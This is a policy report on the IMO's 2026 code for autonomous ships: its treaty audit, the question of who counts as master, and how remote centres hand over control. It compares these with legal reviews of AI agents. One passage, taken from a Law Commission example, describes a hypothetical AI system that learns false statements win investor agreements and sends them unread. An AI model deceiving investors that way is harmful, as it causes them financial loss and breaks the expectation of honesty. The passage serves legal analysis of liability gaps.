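# The International Maritime Organization's rules for autonomous ships as a precedent for rules on AI agents

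## How shipping is regulated, and why ships without crews do not fit

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can operate, to varying degrees, independently of human interaction. The term covers both a container ship steered by software while the crew watches and a small survey vessel that sails with no one aboard while an operator on land watches its cameras. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency through which states agree on rules for international shipping, adopted its first safety code for such ships, the MASS Code. The code is voluntary for now, but the IMO plans a binding version for 2032.

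An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on the world through software with little human direction. Most of the law that applies to such a system assumes that a human acts and can answer for the act. Shipping ran into the same problem, with rules that are older and more detailed than those in most fields. Over nine years, the IMO has audited its treaties, debated which human answers for a ship with no crew, and written a code that states can try before it becomes binding. The IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) also uses the term "agent", which it defines as a human or software responsible for performing or supervising control actions. This definition leaves open what it means for software to be responsible.

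### The IMO and the treaties

Ships carry more than 80% of global trade, according to the IMO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A single ship may have a Greek owner, a Panamanian registration and a Filipino crew, and call at ports in five countries in a month, so no state can regulate it well alone. States founded the IMO through a 1948 convention, and it first met in January 1959. It now has 176 member states and a staff of about 300 in London. The member states, not the staff, make the rules, in committees on which every member has a seat.

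The Maritime Safety Committee (MSC), which the IMO describes as its highest technical body, deals with how ships are built, equipped and manned, as well as collision prevention, dangerous cargoes and accident investigations. It led the work on autonomous ships and adopted the code at its 111th session, MSC 111. The Legal Committee dates from 1967, when the wreck of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* raised legal questions that nobody at the IMO was responsible for answering. Much of its work since has concerned liability and compensation. The Facilitation Committee tries to cut the paperwork of international shipping. Its work bears on autonomy because a ship may arrive in port with nobody on board to hand over the papers.

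This report refers often to four treaties. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), whose current version dates from 1974, is the main treaty on how ships are built, equipped and run. COLREG (1972) contains the rules for preventing collisions, such as which ship gives way, what lights to show and how to keep a lookout. STCW (1978) covers how seafarers are trained and certified and how they stand watch. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) provides the legal framework for the other three and sets the duties of states towards ships under their flag. The IMO cannot amend UNCLOS, because it is not an IMO treaty, so any rule the IMO writes for autonomous ships must comply with it.

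### Who enforces the rules

The IMO has no power to enforce its conventions, as IMO's *Conventions* states. Governments have to write each treaty into national law and then apply it. The IMO does, however, have authority to vet how states train and certify seafarers under STCW.

Most of that work falls to the flag State, the state where the ship is registered. Its maritime authority, which IMO texts call "the Administration", certifies the ship and sets the penalties for breaches. Few administrations have enough surveyors to do this alone, so they rely on classification societies, non-governmental bodies that write technical standards for ships and carry out surveys on a flag State's behalf. The MASS Code keeps this arrangement, under which either the Administration or an organisation it recognises should issue a ship's MASS Safety Certificate. Japan took a similar approach with the container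 ship *Genbu*. The Nippon Foundation (2026), a Japanese charity that pays for much of the country's work on autonomous ships, reports that the classification society ClassNK certified the vessel on 26 January 2026 and that the transport ministry gave its own approval by the end of the month.

Port States check flag States by inspecting foreign ships, a right that goes back to the SOLAS convention of 1929, according to the European Maritime Safety Agency's *IMO legal framework*. Under IMO's *Port State Control*, an inspector normally looks only at whether the certificates are valid. A closer inspection requires clear grounds for believing that the ship does not match its certificates, or that the master or crew do not know essential procedures on board. If the inspector finds the ship dangerous, the port State can stop it from sailing. The test of whether the master and crew know the procedures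 is hard to apply to a ship without a crew, because there is nobody aboard to question.

Ships are also subject to the rules of coastal States, whose waters they pass through or work in. *Reach Remote 1*, a 24-metre Norwegian vessel for inspecting the seabed, sails with no one aboard. Norway's maritime authority certified it, but that did not settle whether it could work off the British coast. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026) describes how the British agency and its Norwegian counterpart had to find a "regulatory pathway" for the vessel. Case-by-case agreement worked for two friendly neighbours and one small vessel, but it isn't clear that it would work for a cargo ship passing a dozen coasts. At least one government does not want to leave the matter to flag States. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee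 on its 111th session* (2026) records a State reiterating its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters.

### How a voluntary code becomes binding

An IMO code is a set of detailed technical rules separate from the treaties. The MSC can adopt a code by resolution as a recommendation, which leaves states free to decide how far to apply it. The code becomes law when the parties to SOLAS amend the treaty so that one of its chapters requires ships to comply with it.

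The code for dangerous goods took this route. It was adopted as a recommendation in 1965, according to IMO's *The International Maritime Dangerous Goods (IMDG) Code*. The code covers how to pack and stow hazardous cargo and which substances to keep apart. In 2002, states amended chapter VII of SOLAS to make the code mandatory from 1 January 2004, according to the trade news site MarineLink. But some passages, including parts of the provisions on training and security, remained recommendations.

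Amendments to the older treaties used to stall because they took effect only once a set share of the parties, usually two thirds, had formally accepted them, and most governments never did. None of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 to the 1960 version of SOLAS received enough acceptances. The 1974 version uses what the IMO calls tacit acceptance for most of its technical parts. An amendment counts as accepted after two years unless more than a third of the parties, or parties that together own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. The MSC can shorten the period to one year. Amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

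Under tacit acceptance, silence counts as consent, so a state that dislikes a rule needs allies to block it. This helps explain how the IMO can plan to make the MASS Code binding in five and a half years, when the dangerous goods code took 39. But the procedure does not fully explain those 39 years, because the 1974 treaty included tacit acceptance long before 2002. Presumably states were slow to agree that the code should be binding at all, which no amendment procedure can speed up.

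### Rules that assume a crew

The MASS Code's preamble begins with the problem that states developed the existing IMO instruments on the basis that a ship will have "at least a required minimum level of manning on board". Hundreds of provisions on other subjects relied on this assumption without needing to state it as a rule.

IMO's *Autonomous shipping* lists provisions on manual operations and on bridge alarms among the common gaps found in the audit of the treaties. If a rule requires an alarm on the bridge and the bridge is empty, the ship can comply even though no one hears the alarm. Moving the alarm to a control room on land would let someone hear it, but might put the ship in breach. One solution is to treat the control room as part of the bridge. The MASS Code lets an Administration do this for a remote operations centre, which is a place away from the ship from which people can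 operate some or all of its functions. At MSC 111, one delegation objected that there was too little experience with such centres to decide the point.

The lookout requirement raises a different problem. The collision rules expect someone to watch and listen. Cameras, radar and microphones can gather the same signals, perhaps more of them, and a generous reader could say that software which processes them is keeping a lookout. A stricter reader would answer that the rule requires judgement, which sensors lack. States could settle this dispute by agreeing on what "lookout" means, without amending the treaty. Firefighting is harder to resolve by interpretation. Where a rule relies on crew members to fight fires, the designer needs another means of extinguishing a fire, however "crew" is defined.

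Each of these rules serves a purpose that still applies without a crew, but its wording requires a person in a particular place to fulfil it. The MASS Code therefore applies to a ship function by function. A ship is a MASS if technology augments or replaces work the crew would otherwise do in conducting or controlling it; extra automation alone does not qualify. A vessel with a dozen people aboard can fall under the code for its navigation and under the ordinary rules for everything else.

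### What is sailing in 2026

Most ships called autonomous still carry a crew. The largest programme is Japan's MEGURI2040, which the Nippon Foundation launched in February 2020. Six vessels made demonstration voyages in its first stage, between January and March 2022. The second stage put four vessels into commercial service, supported by two centres on land, one fixed and one in a trailer that can be moved out of a disaster area. According to the shipping company NYK (2026), each stage cost roughly 10 billion yen, and the foundation paid more than 80% of it. The sizes below come from The Nippon Foundation (2026). Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume.

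| Ship | Type | Gross tonnage | Length | Route | Passed state inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Olympia Dream Seto* | Passenger ferry | 942 | 65.56 m | Shin-Okayama to Shodoshima island | December 2025 |
| *Genbu* | Container ship, newly built | 5,689 | 134.9 m | Kobe to Tokyo, with stops | January 2026 |
| *Hokuren Maru No. 2* | Carrier of wheeled cargo | 11,413 | 173.8 m | Hitachi to Kushiro, about 1,600 km round trip | March 2026 |
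| *Mikage* | Container ship | 749 | 65 m | Kobe to Nagoya | March 2026 |

All four sail at what the project calls Level 4. The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) defines this as fully autonomous navigation in a designated area under certain conditions, a definition borrowed from cars because the IMO was still discussing one for ships. Level 4 ships can still carry a crew. *MEGURI2040 開発概要*, a presentation by the project's director, 桑原 (Kuwabara, 2024), gives the goal of the second stage as commercial voyages run by the ship's own crew alone. The foundation wants autonomous navigation to account for half of Japan's domestic shipping by 2040.

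Norway has moved people ashore one job at a time. The electric container ship *Yara Birkeland* is 80 metres long (Kongsberg, *first electric autonomous ship*) and carries the equivalent of 120 standard containers (Blenkey, *Zero-emission, zero-crew box ship makes first trip*). It takes fertiliser 11 nautical miles from a factory at Porsgrunn to the harbour at Brevik. The owner, Yara, dates the first fully autonomous voyage, under human supervision, to March 2023, and explained about a year later that three people were still on board "owing to regulatory issues". WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that remote supervision was approved for one ship in July 2025 and for two per operator in October. In February 2026 a technician in a centre ashore began to supervise *Yara Birkeland* and two other ships, *Marit* and *Therese*, at the same time, but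 the bridge teams stayed aboard throughout all these steps.

*This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes three ships, probably the ones already mentioned, whose chief engineer now works on land. The operators want approval to move the navigator ashore next and the captain last. Håvard Nordahl, a SINTEF researcher who works on the approvals, says both the technology and the regulations are immature. That seems a safer reading than the one Yara's remark might suggest, that only the law keeps people on these ships.

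Plans for the high seas are less ambitious. In June 2026 the classification society ABS, the shipowner Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the navigation company Avikus agreed to study how a very large ore carrier of the 325,000-tonne class could sail with its bridge empty for part of a voyage. According to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026), the bridge would be unmanned only in low-risk conditions such as open ocean, and the partners plan to use operating data, including human response times, to set the boundary between human and automated operation. This is a concept study and no ship sails this way yet, but the partners expect the conditionally unmanned bridge to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the MASS Code.

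The Japanese ships and the three Norwegian ones each run between ports in a single country, so one government is the flag State, port State and coastal State, and can grant whatever exceptions the ships need. SOLAS applies mostly to international voyages, and the MASS Code applies to cargo ships under SOLAS, so these ships have shown much more about the technology than about the international rules. *Reach Remote 1*, which operates in British waters, is closer to a real test of those rules.

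### The IMO's work from 2017 to 2026

The MSC took up autonomous ships at its 98th session, in 2017, and began an audit of the treaties it oversees. In June 2019, during the audit, it approved interim guidelines so that states could allow trials of such ships that were at least as safe as the existing rules require. The MSC finished its part of the audit in May 2021 and the Legal Committee finished its part in July. The Facilitation Committee approved its own results in May 2022, and work on a code began that year. The IMO first hoped to adopt the code by the end of 2024, but that December the MSC moved the target to May 2026, which it met. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes it as a code for "AI-enabled and remotely operated commercial ships". The code, which is voluntary, took effect on 1 July 2026. The MSC's agenda for December 2026 includes the design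 of an experience-building phase, in which states apply the voluntary code and report the results before anyone drafts the binding one.

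## Auditing the existing treaties, 2017 to 2021

Nine states proposed the audit to the MSC in 2017: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked the committee to determine how much it would have to amend its rules before autonomous ships could operate safely among crewed ones. The IMO called the work a regulatory scoping exercise. It was meant to sort the existing rules and identify remedies, with new rules to be drafted later.

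### How the audit worked

The MSC approved the method at its 100th session, in December 2018. The working definition of a MASS allows a "varying degree" of independence, which covers almost any modern ship with an autopilot, so the committee divided it into four degrees of autonomy. In degree one, a crew runs the ship with automated processes and decision support. In degree two, people elsewhere control the ship, but seafarers remain on board. In degree three, the ship is controlled remotely with no seafarers on board. In degree four, the ship is fully autonomous, and its operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

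The committee also fixed the list of instruments before the review began. It included only those within its own remit, which IMO lists as SOLAS and fifteen codes that SOLAS makes mandatory, COLREG, STCW, and a handful of others covering subjects such as load lines, containers, tonnage and search and rescue. This limited the work, but it left out UNCLOS, which every IMO rule has to comply with. It also left out MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, which belongs to a different IMO committee, even though the stated aim of the exercise included environmentally sound operation.

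For each instrument, or part of one, a member state volunteered to do the review, and other members could comment on the result. In the first step the reviewers put each provision into one of four classes, separately for each degree of autonomy:

- A: the provision applies to autonomous ships and prevents them from operating.
- B: it applies, does not prevent them, and needs no action.
- C: it applies and does not prevent them, but may need amendment or clarification, or may contain gaps.
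- D: it does not apply to them.

In the second step, the reviewers chose a remedy. Remedy I was to interpret the existing text, or to rely on an "equivalence", a clause that lets a flag State accept a different arrangement if it works as well as the prescribed one. Remedy II was to amend the instrument, remedy III to write a new one, and remedy IV to do none of these. They could combine the first three, so a rating of I–II means interpretation, amendment or both.

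A working group led by Henrik Tunfors of Sweden met from 6 to 12 May 2021 to finish the treaty review, according to IMO's *Regulatory Scoping Exercise for the Use of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (2021). The MSC then published the outcome as circular MSC.1/Circ.1638.

### The collision rules

The circular gives COLREG a rating of I for degree one, I–II for degrees two and three, and II for degree four. The convention's text largely explains this pattern.

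COLREG applies to autonomous ships because its definition of a vessel does not require anyone to be on board. Rule 3(a), which MarineLink presents alongside the IMO's definition of a MASS, covers every description of watercraft used, or capable of use, as a means of transport. A ship without a crew is therefore a vessel and has the same duties to other vessels as a crewed ship.

One of those duties comes from Rule 5, which requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times, "by sight and hearing" and by all other available means, to fully assess the situation and the risk of collision. On a degree-one ship, an officer still does this from the bridge. It is unclear how far the officer may rely on the software, but guidance can settle that without a change to the treaty.

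Remote control makes the wording harder to apply. An operator on land sees a camera picture, and states could agree that this counts as "sight". But sight also determines which rules apply between two ships. Under Rule 3(k), as Knowledge of Sea's *Rule of the Road (COLREG)* reproduces it, ships are in sight of each other only if one "can be observed visually" from the other. The usual rules on who gives way when two ships cross or overtake apply only when they are in sight of each other, and a different rule applies when fog hides them. If a thermal camera picks out a ship through haze that would hide it from a human eye, the operator might treat the ships as in sight while the officer on the other bridge does not, and they would then follow different rules. An agreed interpretation might settle this, or the parties might have to amend the definition, which fits a rating of I–II.

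On a fully autonomous ship there may be no person to make the appraisal. Rule 2 adds that nothing in the convention excuses an owner, master or crew who neglect a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen". On a generous reading, software could keep a lookout, and could follow the practice of seamen by behaving as they would. That relies heavily on interpretation, and amending the convention is more honest.

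The reviewers did not choose a new instrument for COLREG at any degree of autonomy. This makes sense, because a give-way rule works only if both ships follow it. Autonomous ships will share the water with crewed ones for decades, and a separate collision code for them would make collisions more likely.

### The construction rules

Chapter II-1 of SOLAS deals with a ship's structure, stability, machinery and electrical systems. Autonomy affected so many of its regulations that the reviewers suggested a separate instrument.

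The rules on engine rooms show the difficulty of adapting existing regulations to ships without a crew. SOLAS has long allowed engine rooms to be unattended for part of the day, but it requires, among other things, an alarm system that reaches the bridge and the engineers' cabins. The rules therefore rely on an engineer being on board to respond. A ship with nobody on board would need another way to do whatever that engineer would have done. A drafter could rewrite each regulation of this kind, but the chapter would fill up with exceptions that most ships never use.

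A separate code does less harm here than it would in the collision rules. How one ship is built and equipped matters little to the officer on the bridge of another, so two ships can meet safely even if they were built to different rules.

### Eleven gaps and one code

The reviewers found eleven gaps or themes that recurred across the treaties. IMO describes the ones that the MSC gave high priority:

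- the meaning of "master", "crew" and "responsible person", above all in degrees three and four;
- what a remote control centre must be able to do;
- whether a remote operator counts as a seafarer;
- terminology, including an internationally agreed definition of a MASS.

The other gaps included manual operations and bridge alarms, watchkeeping, the information a ship must carry, and work that the rules expect from people on board (fighting fires, securing cargo, maintenance). Search and rescue was also a gap, because the law of the sea relies on passing ships to pick up people in distress, and a ship with nobody on board would have difficulty doing so.

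The high-priority issues all concern who holds a legal role and what the words mean, not whether the software is good enough. Many of the lesser gaps depend on how these issues are resolved. If a remote operator is a seafarer, for instance, the existing law on seafarers' training can apply. The MSC said these issues needed policy decisions before it could settle the rest of the work.

The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members survey ships for flag States, made the fullest argument for a single code. Its *Regulatory Scoping Exercise for the Use of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (2021), submitted three months before the MSC finished, pointed out that the preferred remedies for the SOLAS chapters ranged from I to IV. A committee that followed them one by one would have interpreted one chapter, amended the next and left a third alone, though the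 same few problems ran through all of them. IACS thought the changes would be hard to coordinate and slow to finish. It also worried that large-scale amendments for a few autonomous ships could confuse the rules for ordinary ships, which will make up most of the world's fleet for a long time. It recommended a new SOLAS chapter containing the concept and definitions, supported by a MASS Code containing the detail, modelled on the existing arrangement for special purpose ships.

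The MSC reached much the same view in May 2021. It preferred a goal-based instrument, which states the required result and how to demonstrate it but leaves the technical means open, and suggested that this could be a MASS Code for all four degrees of autonomy. Haikkola (2021), in *IMO Maritime Safety Committee Gives New Guidance for Vessel Autonomy*, reports that the committee accepted the approach by consensus.

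This conclusion came from reading the reviews side by side. It does not follow from the individual ratings, several of which recommend something else. Germany had urged the committee, in an earlier paper that IACS quotes with approval, to develop a common understanding of the recurring gaps. Comparing the reviews proved more useful than choosing a remedy for any one treaty.

The Legal Committee found less need for change in its own conventions, which deal with matters such as liability, salvage and wreck removal. It concluded that autonomous ships could fit within them without major adjustments or a new instrument, although some conventions might need interpretation or amendment. The roles of the master and the remote operator were again open questions, this time because liability can depend on them. The Facilitation Committee looked at the formalities of arrival and departure, where the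 main difficulty is deciding who supplies and receives information when nobody is on board. The three audits suggest that autonomy causes the most problems for rules that tell people on board what to do, and far fewer for rules about who pays afterwards, because there is still a shipowner to sue.

### Weak points of the method

The MSC set its definition of an autonomous ship and its four degrees of autonomy before anyone had checked the treaties against them. The degrees proved awkward because they mix up where the controller is, whether seafarers are on board, and whether a human or a machine decides. The Japanese ships that navigate themselves with a crew on board fit none of the four comfortably. An ore carrier that leaves its bridge unstaffed only in open ocean might change degree during a voyage, depending on how one reads degree one.

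IACS noted that the volunteer states had coped by making their own assumptions and interpretations. Two reviewers could therefore picture different ships and rate the same kind of provision differently. IACS wanted the degrees redone by function, with requirements for each task in which a machine replaces a person or a remote operator replaces someone on board. It split a task into four phases: being aware of the situation, analysing the alternatives, deciding, and acting. For each phase, one can ask whether a human or a device does it. The MASS Code later replaced the four degrees with an approach based on function.

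The method had some merit. IACS also observed that the reviewers had identified many of the same gaps despite their different assumptions, which is decent evidence that the gaps are real. The degrees gave a large group of states, most of which had never certified such a ship, four fixed cases to discuss. Haikkola considered the outcome "clear guidance on the way ahead". That seems fair for the general direction of the work, but I-to-IV ratings based on different assumptions are poor guidance on any particular treaty.

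The result for STCW shows how a rating can mislead. The reviewers chose remedy IV, "none", for fully autonomous ships because the convention covers only seafarers serving on board, and such a ship has no seafarers on board. This reading of the treaty is correct, but someone may still be supervising the ship from land, and the main treaty on maritime training would then not cover that person's training. The same rating could therefore apply to a treaty that has no problem or to one that no longer covers anyone. The problem became visible only in the separate list of common gaps, which includes the question of whether a remote operator is a seafarer.

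The priorities are inconsistent too. The International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which requires shipping companies to run a documented safety management system, ranked low, while Chapter IX of SOLAS, a short chapter that makes the ISM Code binding, ranked high. The code's low ranking is hard to defend on substance, because the code has a section on the master's responsibilities and the meaning of "master" was at the top of the MSC's own list. The code may have seemed less urgent because it mostly sets objectives, which a company can meet in different ways.

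Outsiders can at least check such ratings for themselves, because the circular, which IMO offers for download, contains the full analysis of the treaties.

### Audits of existing law for AI agents

Nobody has carried out a comparable review of the law on AI agents, but two recent works have a similar purpose. The Law Commission, the public body that recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, published the discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) to help identify the areas most in need of reform. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) maps the European Union's rules for companies that provide agents.

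| | Law covered | Sorted by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO scoping exercise | A closed list of treaties and codes | Provision and degree of autonomy | Class A–D and remedy I–IV |
| Law Commission | Law of England and Wales, through examples | Themes, such as autonomy and reliance on AI | Open questions, no proposals for reform |
| Nannini and colleagues | The EU's AI Act and related EU laws | Nine categories of agent | Twelve compliance steps for providers |

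The Law Commission takes individual rules and works through cases in which nobody may be liable, without trying to be exhaustive. One example is section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, which makes it a crime to mislead investors knowingly or recklessly. A company lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements bring in more agreements, and sends them without any human reading them. Nobody can prosecute the system, because it is not a legal person. The company did not know about the statements, and a prosecutor may struggle to show that it was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably.

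In the IMO's terms this is a class C provision, meaning that it applies and prevents nothing but may contain a gap. Most gaps in shipping law have a quite different effect. A ship that cannot satisfy SOLAS does not get its certificates, so the owner has a strong reason to want the gap closed. The company in the Law Commission's example can carry on until someone complains, and the investors bear the loss. Firms that use AI agents are therefore unlikely to press for an audit as hard as the states with autonomous ships did.

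The Law Commission also considers whether a gap matters, which the IMO's classes leave out. In another of its examples, a well-tested household robot injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover. A court might well find that some injury of this kind was foreseeable, since even a very small risk can be foreseeable. It might also find that the makers took every reasonable precaution, in which case they were not negligent and owe nothing. The Law Commission points out that nobody is liable for some harms even when only humans are involved. A gap calls for reform if it defeats the purpose of the rule.

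Nannini and colleagues come closer to the IMO's procedure, because they connect particular actions to particular laws. An agent that screens job applications counts as high-risk under the AI Act and also triggers the data protection rules on automated decisions. An agent that answers customers' questions has lighter transparency duties, unless it becomes part of decisions on credit or insurance. An agent's duties depend on the field it works in, what it does to the outside world, and whose rights it affects. The AI Act does not define "agent", and Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin by listing an agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. IACS had given the IMO similar advice when it asked it to use functions instead of degrees of autonomy.

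They also find something close to a class A result. In their view, a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts after release in ways that nobody can trace. But their remedies are for providers, who must comply with the law as it stands. A legislature would still need to decide whether to interpret the Act, amend it or leave the prohibition in place, since the requirements may be intended to keep such agents off the market.

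Neither work has a closed list of instruments. Nannini and colleagues name seven EU laws besides the AI Act, from the data protection regulation to the revised product liability directive, but add "sector-specific legislation", an open-ended category. Their table of agents adds laws on copyright, electronic privacy and investment services. The list grows with the tasks people give to agents. The IMO could close its list because a ship remains a ship however it is steered, and because the committee that did the audit was also responsible for the rules.

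No international body has that position for AI agents. The EU's institutions could list their own legislation, but not the contract and criminal law of the member states. A more practical list would cover one field at a time, and the authority in charge of that field's rules would review them. A financial regulator, for example, could check how its rules apply to agents that trade or give advice, and leave recruitment to another authority. The Law Commission already works this way in its full projects. It has completed one on automated vehicles and is working on another on aviation autonomy. The law firm Freshfields reports that the commission's pending review of product liability will consider AI. Each of these subjects is narrow enough to review in full. But an agent may book a flight, move money and sign a contract in one afternoon, so somebody would still have to compare the separate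 audits for shared gaps, as the IMO did with its treaties.

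## Deciding who is the master when nobody is on board

The audit had put the meaning of "master", the person in command of a ship, near the top of the IMO's open questions. The ITF, the international federation of transport workers' unions, also wanted that word and the status of remote operators clarified. Nobody could draft a code without settling the matter, because several chapters would have to state who approves the voyage plan, who receives the alarms and who turns the ship round when somebody is drowning.

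### Why a ship must have a master

Article 94 of UNCLOS requires a flag State to put each of its ships "in the charge of" a properly qualified master and officers, with a crew whose numbers suit the ship's type, size, machinery and equipment. A flag State could argue that a ship built to sail itself needs no crew. It would struggle to argue that the ship needs no master, because the article does not make that requirement depend on the type of ship. But "in the charge of" does not clearly require the master to be on board. The IMO cannot amend UNCLOS, so its drafters had some room to move the master ashore and almost none to abolish the post.

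SOLAS gives the master many more specific duties. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group* (2024) reproduces a list of them that the organisation's staff compiled to find out which ones somebody else could take on. For example, after loading and before departure, the master must determine the ship's trim and stability and check that the ship is upright. A flag State may already accept the use of a computer for the calculation, and a master on land could read the result, but under the treaty a particular person, the master, must still reach the conclusion.

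### Who could be in command

A joint working group of the MSC, the Legal Committee and the Facilitation Committee considered the question and, in April 2023, ruled out a ship with no human master. Without a master, flag States would have trouble complying with article 94, and each of the master's duties under SOLAS would need a new holder. The argument for allowing such a ship is that if software makes every decision, the person named as master may have done nothing to cause an accident, and the law could place the duties directly on the company that runs the ship. The group agreed that a human master should be responsible whatever the mode of operation and should have the means to intervene. Whether the master had to be on board would depend on the technology and on who else was aboard.

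When the group met again in May 2024, one delegation argued for keeping the master on board. According to IMO's record, it said that the master has overriding authority and responsibility for the ship, the people on it and the environment, and that technology does not change this role. The delegation thought that the ISM Code on safety management implied a master on the ship. It accepted that a master might sometimes work from a remote operations centre, but feared that unclear conditions for the transfer would undermine the existing rules. A master on the ship also remains in command when the link to land fails, which is a practical argument for the delegation's position.

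Others in the group thought that a master could serve from land with a good enough connection and a backup plan. If the connection failed while crew were on the ship, one of them with a master's qualifications could take over until it was restored. The objection was that qualifications alone do not show that a person is ready to take command. A spare master would presumably have to follow the voyage closely enough to step in at any moment, which would remove much of the benefit of having the master ashore.

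Staff at a centre on land work in shifts, so a ship with its master ashore would probably have several masters in turn. Some delegates worried that frequent changes would make it hard for any of them to exercise real authority. Participants in the same discussion noted that ferry companies already change masters this way.

The remaining option was one master for several ships. Moving each ship's master ashore frees a cabin, but shipowners save on salaries only if one master commands several ships. The joint group supported the idea in principle in 2023 and asked the committees to work out the conditions. Two years later they had not done so, according to Germany's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), a draft submission to the MSC. Its co-sponsors, who included the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom, the shipmasters' federation and ITF, wanted the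 voluntary code to keep the existing manning principles and to leave command of several ships to the experience-building phase. The unions and the shipmasters have jobs to protect, but the argument is sound without that motive, because nobody had yet worked out what such a master would do in an emergency.

### The answer in the code

The text that IMO adopted in May 2026 settles most of these points in paragraph 8.7.3 and section 14.2.1. It uses "should" throughout because the code is voluntary.

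- A human master should be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation, and should have the means to intervene when necessary (8.7.3). This responsibility covers safe operation at all times (14.2.1.10).
- The master may be on the ship or at a remote operations centre (14.2.1.11).
- If crew or anyone else is on board, the master should be there too (14.2.1.12).
- More than one master may hold responsibility during a voyage (14.2.1.13), but only one at any given time (14.2.1.14).

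The rule on people aboard closely follows the wording Germany and its co-sponsors proposed. It avoids the argument about lost connections, because a ship with people aboard also has its master aboard. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* reports that the MSC reaffirmed the rule when it finished the text.

The rule is expensive for companies that keep a small crew on board. A company that replaces nineteen of a ship's twenty seafarers with software must still keep a master on board because one seafarer remains. The code would give the Norwegian operators who plan to move the captain ashore last little choice but to do so.

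Other chapters give the master some power to go with the responsibility. Under IMO's provisions on navigation, the software should not be able to use a voyage plan, or a change to one, until the master has approved it. The master should receive alerts at all times. The company's safety management system should also preserve the master's overriding authority, meaning the right to put safety ahead of the company's preferences.

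### A handover between two centres

Suppose a cargo ship with nobody aboard is crossing the Indian Ocean. A centre in Norway has run it during the day, and a centre in Singapore is due to take over for the night.

Much of the preparation happens long before the handover. Under the IMO's code, the Singapore centre needs a certificate for this particular ship, and the ship's own record should list the centre. The incoming master needs qualifications at least as high as those STCW requires, extra training in remote operation, and familiarity with the centre, the ship and the ship's systems.

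Before taking command, the incoming master must establish situational awareness, which under the code includes perceiving the surroundings and the state of the ship's systems, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. Say the radar shows a fishing fleet 12 nautical miles ahead, the ship is making 12 knots, and one of its two satellite links has failed. The incoming master needs to know all of this and work out that the ship will reach the fleet in an hour with no spare link. The outgoing master might reasonably keep command until the ship is past the fleet. The code requires "sufficient time" for a handover but doesn't specify a number of minutes.

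The two centres then synchronise their information and transfer control. The ship should remain under control throughout, with only one location able to control it at a time. Equipment at the centre and on board should show which location has control.

The rules on transferring command and on transferring control are in different chapters, and neither chapter expressly requires the two transfers to happen together. If the centre in Singapore takes control at 20:00 and its master accepts command at 20:05, the master in Norway is responsible for five minutes for a ship that the Norwegian centre cannot steer. Paragraph 8.7.3 weighs against such a gap because it says a master should have the means to intervene. A careful company would write a procedure that makes both transfers happen at the same moment and records the time.

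Transferring control is harder in an emergency. Under the code, operation should be transferable even while a centre is failing, but if the Norwegian centre loses power, there may be no time for a proper briefing. The ship may then have to enter a fallback state, a safe condition its designers defined in advance, while the Singapore master learns what is happening.

### What the code leaves open

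Paragraph 14.2.1.14 limits each ship to one master at a time, but it doesn't stop one person from being master of several ships. Other parts of IMO's code provide for centres that run several ships. Such a centre needs a manning document for each ship and a common plan for watches, which every flag State concerned must approve. Workstations that show alerts for several ships should let an operator pass one ship's alerts to a colleague. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require reviewing the approval again.

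None of this settles whether one person may command two ships at once. If one ship catches fire, the master should be able to take control of it until the emergency is over. The other ship then needs a new master, who needs time to learn its situation. Norway has a technician ashore who supervises three ships, but each of them still has a bridge team, so the arrangement does not test whether one person can command several ships.

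Delegation is also unsettled. The joint group agreed in 2024 that a master can delegate certain tasks, but not overriding responsibility and authority. It did not specify which tasks. IMO records that in May 2026 the MSC decided the code needed no separate provisions on this "at this stage". The wording of SOLAS gives some help in distinguishing which duties can be delegated. For certain doors in the hull, the master has to ensure that an effective system exists for supervising and reporting their opening and closing, so other people can do the work. For stability, the master personally has to "determine" the result. States could sort the listed duties this way, but they have not yet done so.

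How STCW applies to remote operators has become less definite. MarineLink's *IMO Agrees on Relevance of STCW to Autonomous Shipping* reports an earlier agreement that the convention applies to seafarers on an autonomous ship but not to masters and operators at a remote centre. The code would have to set their training requirements, based on STCW. Under the adopted text, a flag State "may" consider STCW's standards for jobs at the centre, and "may" treat the centre as an extension of the bridge or engine room so that the watchkeeping rules can also apply.

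IMO's code requires remote operators to be qualified at least to the STCW level, whether or not the STCW Convention applies to them. If the convention applies, so does its system of certificates and IMO oversight. If it does not, each flag State decides what counts as equivalent, and two operators in the same room could work under different rules because their ships fly different flags. The MSC plans to write guidance during the experience-building phase and binding standards after that.

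Liability is the least developed of these subjects. According to the IMO, one State at the May 2026 session wanted the preamble to emphasise liability, including possible strict liability for ships with higher levels of autonomy. Under strict liability, the owner pays for the damage without anyone having to prove fault. The adopted preamble does not mention liability.

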